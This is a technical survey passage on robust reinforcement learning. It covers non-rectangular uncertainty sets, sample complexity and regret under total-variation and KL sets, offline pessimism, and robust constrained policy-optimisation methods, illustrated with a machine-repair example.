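Without rectangularity, the outer step stays the same, but evaluating a policy is NP-hard. Li and colleagues describe the kernels by a parameter vector $\xi$ in a compact convex set, with transition probabilities that are affine in $\xi$. For the machine with limited wear, $\xi$ is the pair $(x,y)$. They search over $\xi$ directly, without forming the rectangular hull.

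In the wear example, simple gradient search finds the correct robust value. Increasing either kind of wear lowers the value of waiting, so the search reaches the limit $x+y=1$. Along that limit, the value falls steadily to its minimum of 8.475 at $x=1$. In general, though, the value may have several local minima, and a gradient search can stop at one that isn't the lowest.

The first of their two evaluation methods, *projected Langevin dynamics*, adds random noise to every gradient step and then moves $\xi$ back into its set if it has left. The noise lets the search escape local minima, and over a long run the search stays mostly near the global minimum. The method solves the evaluation problem to global optimality but is inefficient, as expected from the hardness result. Still, Li and colleagues report that its running time on rectangular sets was competitive with the best deterministic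 gradient methods.

Their second method adapts conservative policy iteration to nature's choice of kernel, changing the kernel a little at a time. It is efficient but approximate, and its error bound grows with a measure of how far the uncertainty set is from rectangular. This error vanishes for rectangular sets, where the method reaches precision $\varepsilon$ in order $S^2/\varepsilon^2$ iterations. By their comparison, the iteration bound for DRPG's gradient search over kernels has an extra factor of $S^3A$, which is ten million for 100 states and 10 actions.

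Li and colleagues also improve the policy, using an *actor-critic* algorithm. The critic searches for the worst kernel, and the actor takes a projected gradient step under the kernel the critic finds. They prove that the algorithm reaches a gap of $\varepsilon$ in order $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations, using a gradient dominance result adapted from multi-agent reinforcement learning. They present it as the first complete method with a global guarantee for non-rectangular sets, since DRPG relied on an unspecified oracle for the inner search in such sets.

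The guarantee depends on the assumption that every kernel in the s-rectangular hull is irreducible. The wear set satisfies this assumption because a working machine breaks with probability at least 0.01 and a broken one returns to work with probability at least 0.3.

The bound limits the number of iterations but not the running time. Each actor step needs a kernel that is close to the worst in the whole set, and in the worst case the critic needs exponential time to find one, unless P = NP or a similarly surprising result holds. If the approximate method is used as the critic instead, each iteration is fast, but the actor may be improving the policy against a kernel that is not the worst one.

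## Learning a robust policy from nominal data

The algorithms above need accurate robust action values in every state, and a learner has to estimate these from data on the nominal environment. How much data this takes depends on how much control the learner has over which states it samples. Some simulators let it start from any state. If it can only interact with the nominal environment, it has to reach a state before it can collect data there. If it has only a fixed dataset, it cannot choose which states to sample.

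### A simulator that can start anywhere

A *generative model* is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The standard method draws the same number of next states for each state-action pair, uses the observed frequencies as the nominal kernel, builds the uncertainty set around that kernel, and runs robust value iteration.

The number of samples needed does not depend on any visitation ratio. Suppose the estimated worst-case value of the next state is off by at most $e$ at every state and action. The error in a policy's robust value is then at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times an average of these errors, weighted by visits under some kernel in the set. The weights add up to one under every kernel, so the average cannot exceed $e$. However, the learner must sample all $SA$ pairs, including many that hardly matter. This takes little effort in the wear-stage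 example, because a simulator can start at stage 20.

Learning a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in an ordinary MDP takes $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2\big)$ samples in total, up to constants and logarithms. The table gives the factor by which each uncertainty set changes this number, according to results that Wang and colleagues collect or prove in their 2026 paper on KL sets. Here $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive nominal probability.

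| Set | Factor that suffices | Factor known to be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\min\{1,(1-\gamma)/\sigma\}$ | the same |
| Chi-squared | $1+\max\{\sigma,\sqrt\sigma\}/(1-\gamma)$ | $1+\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Contamination | $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ | |
| KL, $\sigma\le1$ | $\min\{e^{2\sigma/p_{\min}},\,1+2\sqrt\sigma/p_{\min},\,2/p_{\min}\}+\sqrt\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ | see below |
| KL, $1\le\sigma<\log(1/p_{\min})$ | $1/p_{\min}+e^\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ | see below |

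Total-variation sets reduce the number of samples needed for learning. The values of different states are at most $1/\sigma$ apart, so errors in the estimated kernel matter less. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the learner needs a tenth as many samples as it would for an ordinary MDP.

The entry for contamination is almost certainly too high. When $\sigma$ is the same in every row, a contamination problem is an ordinary MDP with discount factor $\gamma(1-\sigma)$, and a policy's robust shortfall is at most $(1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma)/(1-\gamma)$ times its shortfall in that MDP. Substituting this discount factor and this bound into the rate for ordinary MDPs gives a factor of $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma)$, which is close to the factor for total variation.

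KL sets are harder because the adversary multiplies small probabilities, which also multiplies the errors in their estimates. With a radius of 0.597, the adversary can raise a breakdown probability of 0.0001 to 0.1001. If the estimate is 0.0002, the adversary can raise it to 0.111, so an error of 0.0001 in the data becomes 0.011 in the worst case. In a total-variation ball, the error would have stayed at 0.0001. The ratio of single-step probabilities therefore affects the sample count even though the ratio of visits does not.

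For radii from $1-\gamma$ up to $\log(1/p_{\min})$, Wang and colleagues prove that the factor has to be at least of order

$$\max\Big\{1,\;\frac{\sigma e^\sigma}{1-\gamma},\;\frac{\sigma^2(1-\gamma)}{p_{\min}}\Big\}.$$

For the machine, with $\gamma=0.9$, $p_{\min}=0.01$ and a KL radius of 0.169, the smallest that allows a breakdown probability of 0.11, the sufficient factor is 87 and the necessary one is 2. The best earlier upper bound gave 1,000. The new bound reduces to the ordinary rate when $\sigma$ is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$, because a robust MDP with a tiny uncertainty set is almost an ordinary MDP.

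Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the number of samples needed drops to order $SA/p_{\min}$ and no longer depends on $\varepsilon$. Nature can then force the worst possible successor every time, so the learner only has to find out which successors are possible. For the machine, about 300 draws from state W have a 95% chance of including at least one breakdown.

### States that never occur in training

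Now suppose the learner can only run episodes of $H$ steps in the nominal environment, always from the same start $s_1$. Before episode $k$ it picks a policy $\pi_k$, and its *regret* after $K$ episodes is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_U^*(s_1)-V_U^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big],$$

where $V_U^*$ is the optimal robust value. This is not reward lost during training, which takes place under the nominal kernel. Each term measures how much the policy would lose in the worst case if someone deployed it. A policy drawn at random from the $K$ candidates has an expected shortfall of $\mathrm{Regret}(K)/K$, so the learner makes progress if regret grows more slowly than $K$.

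Lu and colleagues give an example where this is impossible. The reward is 1 per step in a good state and 0 in a bad state. An episode has three steps and starts in the good state, which the agent never leaves under the nominal kernel. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability $p$, and the other does so with a lower probability $q$. The two versions of the problem differ only in which action has probability $p$. The uncertainty set is a total-variation ball of radius $\sigma\le q$ that allows transitions with probability zero under the nominal kernel.

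Nature moves probability $\sigma$ from the good state to the bad one, so the agent is in the bad state at the second step with probability $\sigma$. The wrong action there lowers its chance of a reward at the third step by $p-q$, which adds $\sigma(p-q)$ to the regret per episode. The nominal data are identical in the two versions, so any algorithm chooses wrongly at least half the time in one of them, and its regret there is at least $\tfrac12\sigma(p-q)K$. Stretching the example to $3H$ steps raises the bound to order $\sigma HK$. Since regret cannot exceed the number of steps times the number of episodes, this bound is a fixed fraction of the largest possible regret, however long training lasts.

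The same problem arises with the machine if it never breaks under the nominal kernel. With a generative model, the learner could query the broken state directly.

Lu and colleagues call the obstacle the *curse of support shift*, because the worst-case kernel gives positive probability to states that the nominal kernel never reaches. A very small nominal probability causes the same difficulty. If the good state leads to the bad one with probability $2^{-H}$, the learner needs a number of episodes exponential in $H$ to see the bad state. An earlier paper by Dong and colleagues claimed regret of order $\sqrt K$ for total-variation sets, but both Lu and colleagues and He and colleagues report errors in its proof.

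### When the worst state is worth nothing

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose the *vanishing minimal value* assumption, which states that the optimal robust value is zero in at least one state. A problem with a fail state satisfies it, and so do some problems without one. For example, the nominal kernel may move from an unrewarding state to a rewarding one with probability exactly $\sigma$, and nature can take away all of that probability.

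Under this assumption, the total-variation ball gives the same robust value as a capped-ratio set with $\kappa=1/(1-\sigma)$ and an extra discount of $1-\sigma$ per step. With this cap, the probability of being in a state after $t$ moves is at most $(1-\sigma)^{-t}$ times its nominal value. The extra discount over those moves is $(1-\sigma)^t$, which cancels this factor, so no state gets more weight in the worst case than in the nominal data.

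The hard example violates the assumption because the agent can recover from the bad state, which gives that state a positive value. Adding a fail state to an ordinary MDP changes nothing, because the agent never goes there. In a robust MDP, nature would send the agent to the fail state instead of the bad state, so the choice of action in the bad state would no longer affect the robust value. The learning problem would become easy, but the engineer could not use its solution to decide whether to fix or wait. The assumption is reasonable if the disaster to guard against is irreversible.

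For such problems, Lu and colleagues propose an algorithm named OPROVI-TV. In each episode it estimates the nominal kernel from counts and computes an upper and a lower estimate of the robust values. It then follows the policy that looks best under the upper estimate, which draws the agent towards states and actions it has rarely tried. The lower estimate serves to keep the added bonus small where the values are already known well. The regret is of order $\sqrt{\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\,H^2SAK}$, up to logarithms, and the number of episodes needed for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum is of order

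$$\frac{\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\,H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\sigma=0$ this is the best possible rate for ordinary MDPs. It falls as $\sigma$ grows, as it does with a generative model.

Lu and colleagues apply the result to inventory control, where a retailer learns an ordering rule under simulated demand that may differ from real demand. An emergency state that ends all reward serves as the fail state. The number of states is about the storage capacity plus the largest permitted backlog, and the number of actions is the largest order. For 100 states, orders of up to 20 units, 30-day episodes, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the formula gives 200 million episodes, ignoring constant factors. This is an upper bound, and a retailer may need far fewer, but only a simulator could supply that many.

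They also cover discounted problems with capped-ratio sets if $\kappa\le1/\gamma$, which is about 1.01 for $\gamma=0.99$. This is the same restriction as the earlier cap of $1+1/H$, which kept small changes from compounding over the horizon.

### ORBIT and the square root of the visitation ratio

KL and chi-squared sets give no such protection, because their adversaries can also raise the probability of states where the agent can still earn reward. He and colleagues therefore assume instead that the nominal environment has a moderate supremal visitation ratio $C_{vr}$, the largest factor by which a policy's worst-case kernel raises the probability of being in any state at any step.

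Their algorithm, *Online Robust Bellman Iteration* (ORBIT), repeats the following in each episode:

1. Starting from the last step and working backwards, it computes a robust action value for every state and action, using the dual formula for the chosen divergence and the observed frequencies as the nominal kernel.
2. It adds a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of times it has tried that action in that state at that step, and cuts the result off at the highest reward still obtainable.
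3. It runs the policy that picks the action with the highest resulting value, records the episode and updates the counts.

With high probability, the bonus is large enough that every estimate is an overestimate. The regret in an episode is then at most the estimated robust value of the policy ORBIT runs minus that policy's true robust value. This difference is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along the policy's path under *its worst-case kernel*, but the counts $n$ increase with visits under the nominal kernel.

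Let $q_k$ and $d_k$ be the probabilities of each state-action pair at a given step of episode $k$ under these two kernels. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{s,a}\frac{q_k}{\sqrt{n}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{s,a}q_k}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{s,a}\frac{q_k}{n}}\;\le\;\sqrt K\,\sqrt{C_{vr}\sum_{k}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_k}{n}}.$$

The count of a pair rises by $d_k$ on average in episode $k$, so its terms in the last sum add up roughly like $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots$, and the whole sum is of order $SA\log K$. The ratio appears only under the second square root, so regret grows with $\sqrt{C_{vr}}$, not with $C_{vr}$.

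For total variation sets, the bonus is of order $HS/\sqrt n$. Adding up the $H$ steps gives a regret of order $H^2\sqrt{C_{vr}S^3AK}$, so the learner needs about $C_{vr}S^3AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. For chi-squared sets, the regret has an extra factor of $1+\sqrt\sigma$. For KL sets, the regret contains a term with $1/(\sigma p_{\min})$, and the learner has to know a lower bound on $p_{\min}$ to compute the bonus.

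When a fail state exists, the bound of Lu and colleagues requires far fewer episodes than ORBIT's. With 6 states, 10 actions, 3 steps, $\sigma=\tfrac13$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, their bound is 162,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. ORBIT's is 17.5 million even with $C_{vr}=1$, mostly because of the factor $S^3$.

ORBIT also handles penalised models, in which nature incurs a penalty of $\beta$ per unit of divergence. A total-variation penalty reduces the regret by a factor of $\sqrt S$. A KL penalty removes the need to know $p_{\min}$ but introduces a factor of $e^{H/\beta}$. In one of the experiments below, $H$ is 25 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so this factor is $e^{250}$, more than $10^{108}$. The algorithm still worked in that experiment, but the guarantee explains little of its success.

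### When the lower bound is informative

He et al. also prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order $\sqrt{C_{vr}K}$. As stated, this bound can't hold for every $K$. In their family of problems with $C_{vr}=2^{2A}$, it is of order $2^A\sqrt K$. With $A=10$ actions and $K=10{,}000$ episodes, this is about 102,000, but regret cannot exceed 20,000 because a two-step episode can lose at most 2.

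The construction makes clear when the bound applies. From the start, the agent enters a rare state with probability $p$ under the nominal kernel and $\tilde p$ in the worst case, so $C_{vr}=\tilde p/p$. Otherwise it enters a state that always pays 1. In the rare state, rewards are noisy, with variance 1. One action pays $\Delta$ on average and the rest pay nothing. In a second version of the problem, the action that the learner tries least pays $2\Delta$ instead. The learner tries that action at most $Kp/(A-1)$ times on average, which gives it little evidence about which version it faces. The regrets in the two versions add up to at least

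$$\tfrac14\,\tilde p\,K\Delta\;e^{-2\Delta^2Kp/(A-1)}.$$

The proof requires $\Delta<\tfrac12$. The natural choice is $\Delta=\tfrac12\sqrt{(A-1)/(Kp)}$, which keeps the exponent at $-\tfrac12$ and makes the bound proportional to $\sqrt{\tilde p\,(A-1)\,C_{vr}K}$. This $\Delta$ is below one half only if

$$K>\frac{A-1}{p}=\frac{(A-1)\,C_{vr}}{\tilde p}.$$

For smaller $K$, setting $\Delta$ just below one half keeps the exponential factor at or above $e^{-1/2}$. The bound is then proportional to $\tilde pK$, so regret grows linearly in $K$.

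The visitation ratio thus determines when learning can begin. With 10 actions, $C_{vr}=2^{20}$ and $\tilde p=\tfrac12$, regret can rise linearly for about 19 million episodes before the square-root bound applies. As $p$ goes to zero, this first phase never ends, as in the example of Lu and colleagues.

Similarly, ORBIT's upper bound is below the trivial bound $HK$ only if $K$ exceeds about $C_{vr}S^3AH^2$. The upper and lower bounds depend on $C_{vr}$ and $K$ in the same way. But the lower bound comes from problems with three states and two steps, so it is no evidence that the factors $S^{3/2}$ and $H^2$ in the upper bound are necessary.

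### Three experiments

He and colleagues first tested how $C_{vr}$ affects learning. In a three-step problem, the agent enters a risky state with nominal probability $\beta$ and otherwise a safe state that leads to a reward of $\tfrac12$. In the risky state, one of ten actions leads to a reward of 1 with probability $\tfrac56$, and the other nine do so with probability $\tfrac12$. With a total-variation radius of $\tfrac13$, nature can lower these probabilities to $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac16$ and raise the probability of entering the risky state to $\beta+\tfrac13$. The ratio is largest for the outcome in which the best action fails, whose probability rises from $\beta/6$ to $\tfrac12(\beta+\tfrac13)$, so $C_{vr}=3+1/\beta$.

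A wrong action in the risky state lowers the value by $\tfrac13(\beta+\tfrac13)$, which is at least 0.11, compared with an optimal value of 0.5. With 1,000 episodes and $\beta=0.01$, the agent enters the risky state about ten times, or once per action, which is far too few to find the best action. As expected, the policies that ORBIT learned got worse on average as $\beta$ fell, over 50 repetitions. This confirms the direction of the effect but not the size of the bound, because 1,000 episodes are well below the threshold of about $19{,}000\,C_{vr}$ for this problem.

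The example also depends on the narrow definition of total variation, which forbids transitions that never happen under the nominal kernel. The failed outcome gives no reward and ends the episode, so it is in effect a fail state, and under the wide definition nature would move the agent there directly from the start. The chance of entering the risky state would then never rise above $\beta$, and the problem would be easy. Under the best policy that chance would even fall, because the risky state would have a higher value than the safe one. The definition also matters for the earlier result that nature shifts probability only to fail states, because the proof moves probability to an arbitrary fail state, which the narrow definition may not allow.

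The second experiment compared robust policies with an ordinary one as the environment changed. The problem has five states, three steps and five actions, numbered 0 to 4. At the first step, a higher-numbered action gives slightly more immediate reward but makes the agent less likely to reach a state with a reward of 1 per step. The perturbation diverts a share $q$ of those arrivals to a state with no reward, which the agent never leaves. He and colleagues trained for 1,000 episodes and report that every robust policy did better than the ordinary one once $q$ exceeded 0.6.

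If later choices are optimal, starting with action 0 is worth $0.112+(1-q)$ and starting with action 4 is worth $0.424+0.2(1-q)$. The two are equal at $q=0.61$, a value that depends only on the problem. An ordinary learner picks action 0, and a planner with the total-variation radius of 0.5 used in the test picks action 4. The experiment shows that ORBIT found the cautious policy from 1,000 episodes. In the unperturbed environment, that policy is worth only 0.62, compared with 1.11 for the ordinary one.

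The third was Frozen Lake, a standard benchmark in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal without falling into holes. In training, each move went as intended with probability 0.9 and slipped sideways otherwise. In the tests, the agent moved in the opposite direction with a probability of up to 0.3. Episodes had 25 steps, and the agent earned a reward only for reaching the goal. After 1,000 episodes, the robust versions beat the ordinary one in most settings. The robust versions had an advantage in tuning, because the experimenters chose their radius or penalty from seven candidate values in addition to choosing the size of the bonus.

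The last two problems both contain states from which the agent can never recover, so for total-variation sets they belong to the easy class. Only the first experiment tests the situation that $C_{vr}$ is meant to describe. He and colleagues describe the bonus in their experiments as a constant divided by $\sqrt K$. Taken literally, this gives every action the same bonus, however often the agent has tried it, so the experiments test ORBIT's robust planning more than its exploration.

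### Fixed datasets

An engineer who has only a log of old repairs cannot query a simulator or run new episodes. Whether the log is good enough depends on how often it contains the situations that the best robust policy $\pi^*$ would face under plausible kernels. Two coefficients measure this. To define them, let $d_h(P,\pi^*)(s,a)$ be the probability that $\pi^*$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$ under kernel $P$, and let $b_h(s,a)$ be the frequency of the same pair in the data.

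Shi and Chi's 2024 paper on offline learning with KL sets uses the *robust single-policy clipped concentrability* coefficient,

$$C_{\mathrm{clip}}=\sup_{P\in U}\max_{h,s,a}\frac{\min\{d_h(P,\pi^*)(s,a),\,1/S\}}{b_h(s,a)}.$$

Blanchet and coauthors, in a 2023 paper on double pessimism, use the *robust partial coverage* coefficient,

$$C_{\mathrm{part}}=\sup_{P\in U}\max_{h}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h(P,\pi^*)(s,a)^2}{b_h(s,a)}.$$

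The first is the largest ratio, with the numerator capped at $1/S$. The second is an average of $d_h/b_h$, weighted by the visits of $\pi^*$, so it can't exceed the largest uncapped ratio. Both are infinite if the data lack a pair that $\pi^*$ visits under some kernel in the set.

Discounted visits give simple versions of the clipped and partial coverage coefficients for the machine with $p$ between 0.01 and 0.11. If the log comes from a nominal machine whose operator always fixed it, the clipped coefficient is 10.1, because repairs are 10.1 times as frequent at $p=0.11$ as in the log. The partial coverage coefficient is only 1.75, because even at $p=0.11$ the machine spends just 9% of its time broken. If the operator fixed the machine half the time and waited otherwise, the clipped coefficient rises to 15.7. If the operator always waited, both coefficients are infinite.

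These coefficients play the same role as $C_{vr}$, but they measure different things. $C_{vr}$ compares every policy's state visits under the nominal kernel with its visits under that policy's own worst-case kernel. The offline coefficients consider only $\pi^*$, but they allow every kernel in the set and also include the difference between $\pi^*$ and the policy that produced the data. A small value of one therefore doesn't guarantee a small value of the other. For example, in the maze where standing still gave an infinite visitation ratio, the offline coefficient could still be small if the data came from good runs.

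### Pessimism about the data and the model

ORBIT adds a bonus to uncertain estimates because overestimating an action leads it to try the action and correct the estimate. An offline learner can't correct an overestimate before deployment, so it subtracts a penalty instead. This makes it pessimistic about both the model, through the minimum over $U$, and the data, through the penalty. Shi and Chi subtract a penalty of order $1/\sqrt n$ from each estimated robust action value. Blanchet and coauthors get the same effect with two nested minimums. For each policy, they find the worst case over all nominal kernels consistent with the data and the uncertainty sets around them, then choose the policy whose worst case is best.

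Because of the penalty, only the visits of $\pi^*$ matter. With high probability, the estimated value $\widehat V$ of the learner's policy is no higher than its true robust value. The policy's shortfall is therefore at most $V_U^*-\widehat V$, and an argument like the one for ORBIT bounds this by twice the sum of the penalties along the path of $\pi^*$. The kernel that generates this path is the worst one in $U$ for the *estimated* values. These depend on the data, so the kernel isn't known in advance and the coefficients have to cover every kernel in $U$.

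With $N$ episodes in the log, a pair appears about $Nb_h$ times at step $h$. The penalties at that step then add up to a multiple of

$$\sum_{s}\frac{d_h}{\sqrt{N\,b_h}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{S}{N}\sum_s\frac{d_h^2}{b_h}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{S\,C_{\mathrm{part}}}{N}},$$

where the sum needs only one action per state because $\pi^*$ can be deterministic. The clipped coefficient gives a similar result. By its definition, $b_h\ge\min\{d_h,1/S\}/C_{\mathrm{clip}}$, and inserting this in the first sum bounds it by $2\sqrt{S\,C_{\mathrm{clip}}/N}$. The cut-off at $1/S$ therefore costs at most a factor of 2, and in return the coefficient can be much smaller. If the data cover all pairs equally, $b_h=1/(SA)$ and $C_{\mathrm{clip}}$ is at most $A$. The product $S\,C_{\mathrm{clip}}$ is then at most $SA$, which is the factor in the sample count for a generative model.

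In Lu and colleagues' comparison for total-variation sets, the method of Blanchet and coauthors needs on the order of $C_{\mathrm{part}}H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ samples. A 2022 method by Panaganti and coauthors can fit values with general function classes, but it needs a fail state and data that cover every policy. The main gain from pessimism is that the data need to cover only a single policy. Pessimism also removes the need for a fail state, provided that the data contain the states that nature might send the agent to.

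A more recent offline study by Liu and Xu (2025), cited by He and colleagues, uses a different uncertainty set. In its *linear mixture* models, every kernel is a mixture of known basic kernels, and only the mixing weights are uncertain. For the machine, the basic kernels might describe a new machine and a worn-out one. Data from any state then help to estimate weights that also matter in other states, which eases the coverage problem if the basic kernels are right. The 2026 lower bounds of Wang and colleagues also apply offline, because they hold for a fixed dataset with the same number of independent samples for every state-action pair. For KL sets, rare transitions therefore increase the number of samples needed even when the data are perfectly balanced.

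A pessimistic learner's estimate is, with high probability, a valid lower bound on the robust value of its policy however poor the coverage, even when the coefficient is infinite. But the policy itself may be poor. If the previous operator always waited, the learner has no data on "fix" in the broken state. The penalty then reduces the estimated value of "fix" to the minimum, so the learner keeps waiting, whereas ORBIT would try "fix" the first time the machine broke.

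## Robust trust-region and actor-critic methods in practice

Most of the guarantees so far concern finite problems, where an algorithm can store a separate value and action choice for each state. That isn't possible for a walking robot, whose state is a vector of joint angles and speeds. Its policy is usually a neural network, so an update aimed at one state also changes the actions in others. Methods for such problems simulate runs of the current policy (rollouts), estimate advantages from them and change the policy a little. The rollouts normally come from the nominal kernel.

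### The trust-region bound

The performance difference lemma weights the old policy's advantages by the *new* policy's visits, which the learner hasn't observed yet. The trust-region bound uses the old policy's visits instead and subtracts a penalty for policy change. For a single kernel $P$, let $\bar A(s)$ be the old policy's advantage averaged over the new policy's actions, and let $\mathrm{TV}_s$ be the total-variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in $s$. Then

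$$\rho^\top V^{\pi'}-\rho^\top V^{\pi}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(P,\pi)(s)\Big[\bar A(s)-\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{x}|\bar A(x)|\;\mathrm{TV}_s\Big].$$

The proof reuses the additive bound on visits, with a change of policy instead of a change of kernel. The sum of absolute differences between the two policies' visits is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $\mathrm{TV}_s$, and each unit of difference can add a loss of at most $\max|\bar A|$. Papers usually replace $\mathrm{TV}_s$ with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is never smaller, by Pinsker's inequality.

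If an agent always waits on the machine under its nominal kernel, and an update raises the probability of "fix" by $\alpha$, the bound guarantees a gain of $0.130\,\alpha(1-18\alpha)$. This is positive only for $\alpha$ below $1/18$, and it peaks at 0.0018 when $\alpha=1/36$, out of an available gain of 0.072. The step with the largest guaranteed gain stays at $1/36$ in later updates, so an agent that takes it each time needs 36 updates to raise the probability of "fix" from 0 to 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ it needs 396 updates.

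### When the worst-case kernel moves

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) extends the bound to robust values. Let $P'$ be the new policy's worst-case kernel. The old policy's robust value is at most its value under $P'$, so the robust gain is at least the gain under $P'$. The ordinary bound applies to the gain under $P'$. But $P'$ depends on the new policy, which the algorithm has not yet found, so the paper's method, *robust constrained policy optimisation* (RCPO), takes both the advantages and the visits from the old policy's worst-case kernel. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not be a lower bound.

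A variant of the hub example shows how badly this can fail. Nature sends the agent from H to A or B, and both lead back to H. The current policy earns 0.4 on average in A and 0.5 in B, so nature always picks A, and the robust value from H is 1.89 at $\gamma=0.9$. An update then raises the average reward in A to 0.41 and lowers the average in B to zero. Under the old worst-case kernel the agent never visits B, so the predicted gain is 0.047. RCPO limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies over those same visits, so the change in B doesn't affect this average either. Nature then switches to B, and the robust value drops to zero. With a neural network, the change in B could be a side effect of training in A.

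Sun and colleagues nevertheless claim bounds on worst-case improvement and constraint violation at every update. They use the continuity of the robust value and a change of measure, which reweights one distribution of visits into another. Any such bound must either allow for a loss of 1.89 in the hub, where the measured policy change is tiny, or rely on an assumption that excludes the hub.

What would a valid bound from nominal rollouts look like? Suppose the agent takes the new actions with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows the old policy. Let $\delta$ be the largest change in any row between the nominal kernel and another in the set, as a sum of absolute differences. For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the robust performance difference lemma and the additive bound on visits together give a robust gain of at least

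$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big[\sum_s d(P_0,\pi)(s)\,\bar A_U(s)-\frac{\gamma(\delta+2\alpha)}{1-\gamma}\,\max_x|\bar A_U(x)|\Big].$$

Smaller steps shrink $2\alpha$ but don't change $\delta$. For the switch from "wait" to "fix", the first term in the brackets is 0.011, while the part of the penalty due to $\delta=0.2$ is 1.25. No step size therefore passes the test, even though the switch helps in every state where it changes anything. The switch causes no losses, and bounds on the visitation ratio can replace the $\delta$ penalty if one treats gains and losses separately.

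RCPO is designed for problems with a second reward, such as one for safety, whose robust value must stay above a threshold. The worst kernel for safety may differ from the worst kernel for the main reward, so the algorithm uses both, finding them with the same gradient search over kernels as DRPG. Each update first improves the main reward and then projects the policy back towards the safe set, because a single constrained step may have no solution if the current policy is already unsafe. The update also needs state visits under the worst-case kernel. A learner with rollouts from the nominal kernel could reweight them, but the weights multiply along each rollout, so small single-step ratios compound.

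### Drawing several next states

An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of its values (the critic). The robust natural actor-critic of Zhou et al. (2023) can give its critic worst-case targets by *double sampling*, which draws several next states from the nominal simulator and gives more weight to those with low values. In *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) credit the method with finite-time guarantees for linear and more general value functions.

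If the learner always picks the worst of $m$ draws from state W, the breakdown probability becomes $1-0.99^m$. Two draws raise it from 0.01 to 0.0199, and it takes 12 draws to exceed 0.11. The learner can choose only from the next states it draws, so no new transitions appear and none becomes more than $m$ times as likely. Resampling therefore stays within a capped-ratio set, but its effect still compounds over many steps. In the wear-stage example, two draws per step raise the chance of wear from 0.5 to 0.75, which makes stage 20 about 3,300 times as likely.

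Ma and colleagues report that Zhou and coauthors assume every kernel in the set gives positive probability to every nominal transition. This assumption stops a kernel from removing transitions but doesn't limit how often the agent visits a rare state. The critic's training states still come from nominal rollouts, so resampling corrects the targets without adding data from rare states. A simulator that can restart from the chosen next state could add that data. Resampling also has no effect in a deterministic simulator, where all the draws are the same.

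### Rectified robust policy optimisation

For constrained problems, the standard approach adds the safety reward to the main one with an adjustable weight. Ma and colleagues show that this can fail in robust problems, because the optimal value of the weighted problem may be higher than the value of any safe policy. Their example has two states, with the main reward in one and the safety reward in the other, and the worst kernel for one reward is the best for the other. The example fails as printed because it requires a safety value of 1, and with its parameters no policy has a robust safety value above $2/9$. Their conclusion does hold with a threshold of $1/9$, where the weighted problem has value 1.727 and the best safe stationary policy has value 1.700.

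*Rectified robust policy optimisation* (RRPO) avoids weights. It improves whichever safety reward is below its threshold. If all thresholds are met, it records the main reward's current robust value as a new target, and it improves the main reward when its robust value falls below that target. The guarantee covers the returned policy's robust value and constraint violations, but only up to the remainder proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. It also requires the lower bound $p_{\min}$ on worst-case visits discussed earlier.

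The critic needs only nominal samples and a correction. For the sets in their experiments, each row is $P_0+u$, where the entries of $u$ sum to zero and its Euclidean norm is at most $\beta$. The correction subtracts

$$\gamma\beta\,\Big(\sum_s\big(v(s)-\bar v\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

from each target, where $\bar v$ is the mean of $v$ over states. If rewards depend only on the state and action, this amount is the same in every row, so the robust action values are the nominal ones minus a constant. The policy update is the KL step of mirror descent, in which such a constant cancels. Taken as written, RRPO thus changes the policy in the same direction as a non-robust method would. Robustness acts only through the comparisons with the thresholds, which decide *which* reward to improve.

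Ma and colleagues tested RRPO in a grid of 4 by 6 squares, with $\gamma=0.99$. Reaching the target gives $+1$, a brown block gives $-1$, and every other move gives $-0.1$. The expected discounted cost of hitting blocks or leaving the grid must stay below 0.2. Moves were deterministic in training, but any move could slip in the test. The baseline was CRPO, the non-robust method on which RRPO builds. RRPO learned a longer path that stays safe in slippery conditions, while CRPO took the shortest one. The extra moves lower RRPO's return under the nominal dynamics, since each gives $-0.1$. Ma and colleagues also ran Mountain Car, a standard control problem, and report that RRPO was safer than CRPO across their experiments.

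### Robust adversarial policy optimisation

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (RAPO for short) applies the KL dual to simulated robots. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that limits policy change by clipping. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the nominal simulator.
2. For each visited state and action, draw $m$ next states from an ensemble of $K$ simulators with altered physics.
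3. Combine their estimated values into a soft minimum, using the KL dual. A second network, AdvNet, predicts the multiplier.
4. Update the policy by PPO with these worst-case targets.
5. Give more weight to the simulators in which the policy does badly, up to a second KL limit.

The method needs the ensemble because the simulators are deterministic, and a KL ball around a deterministic transition row contains only that row. The paper claims robustness beyond the sampled simulators, but the soft minimum gives no weight to next states that none of those simulators produced.

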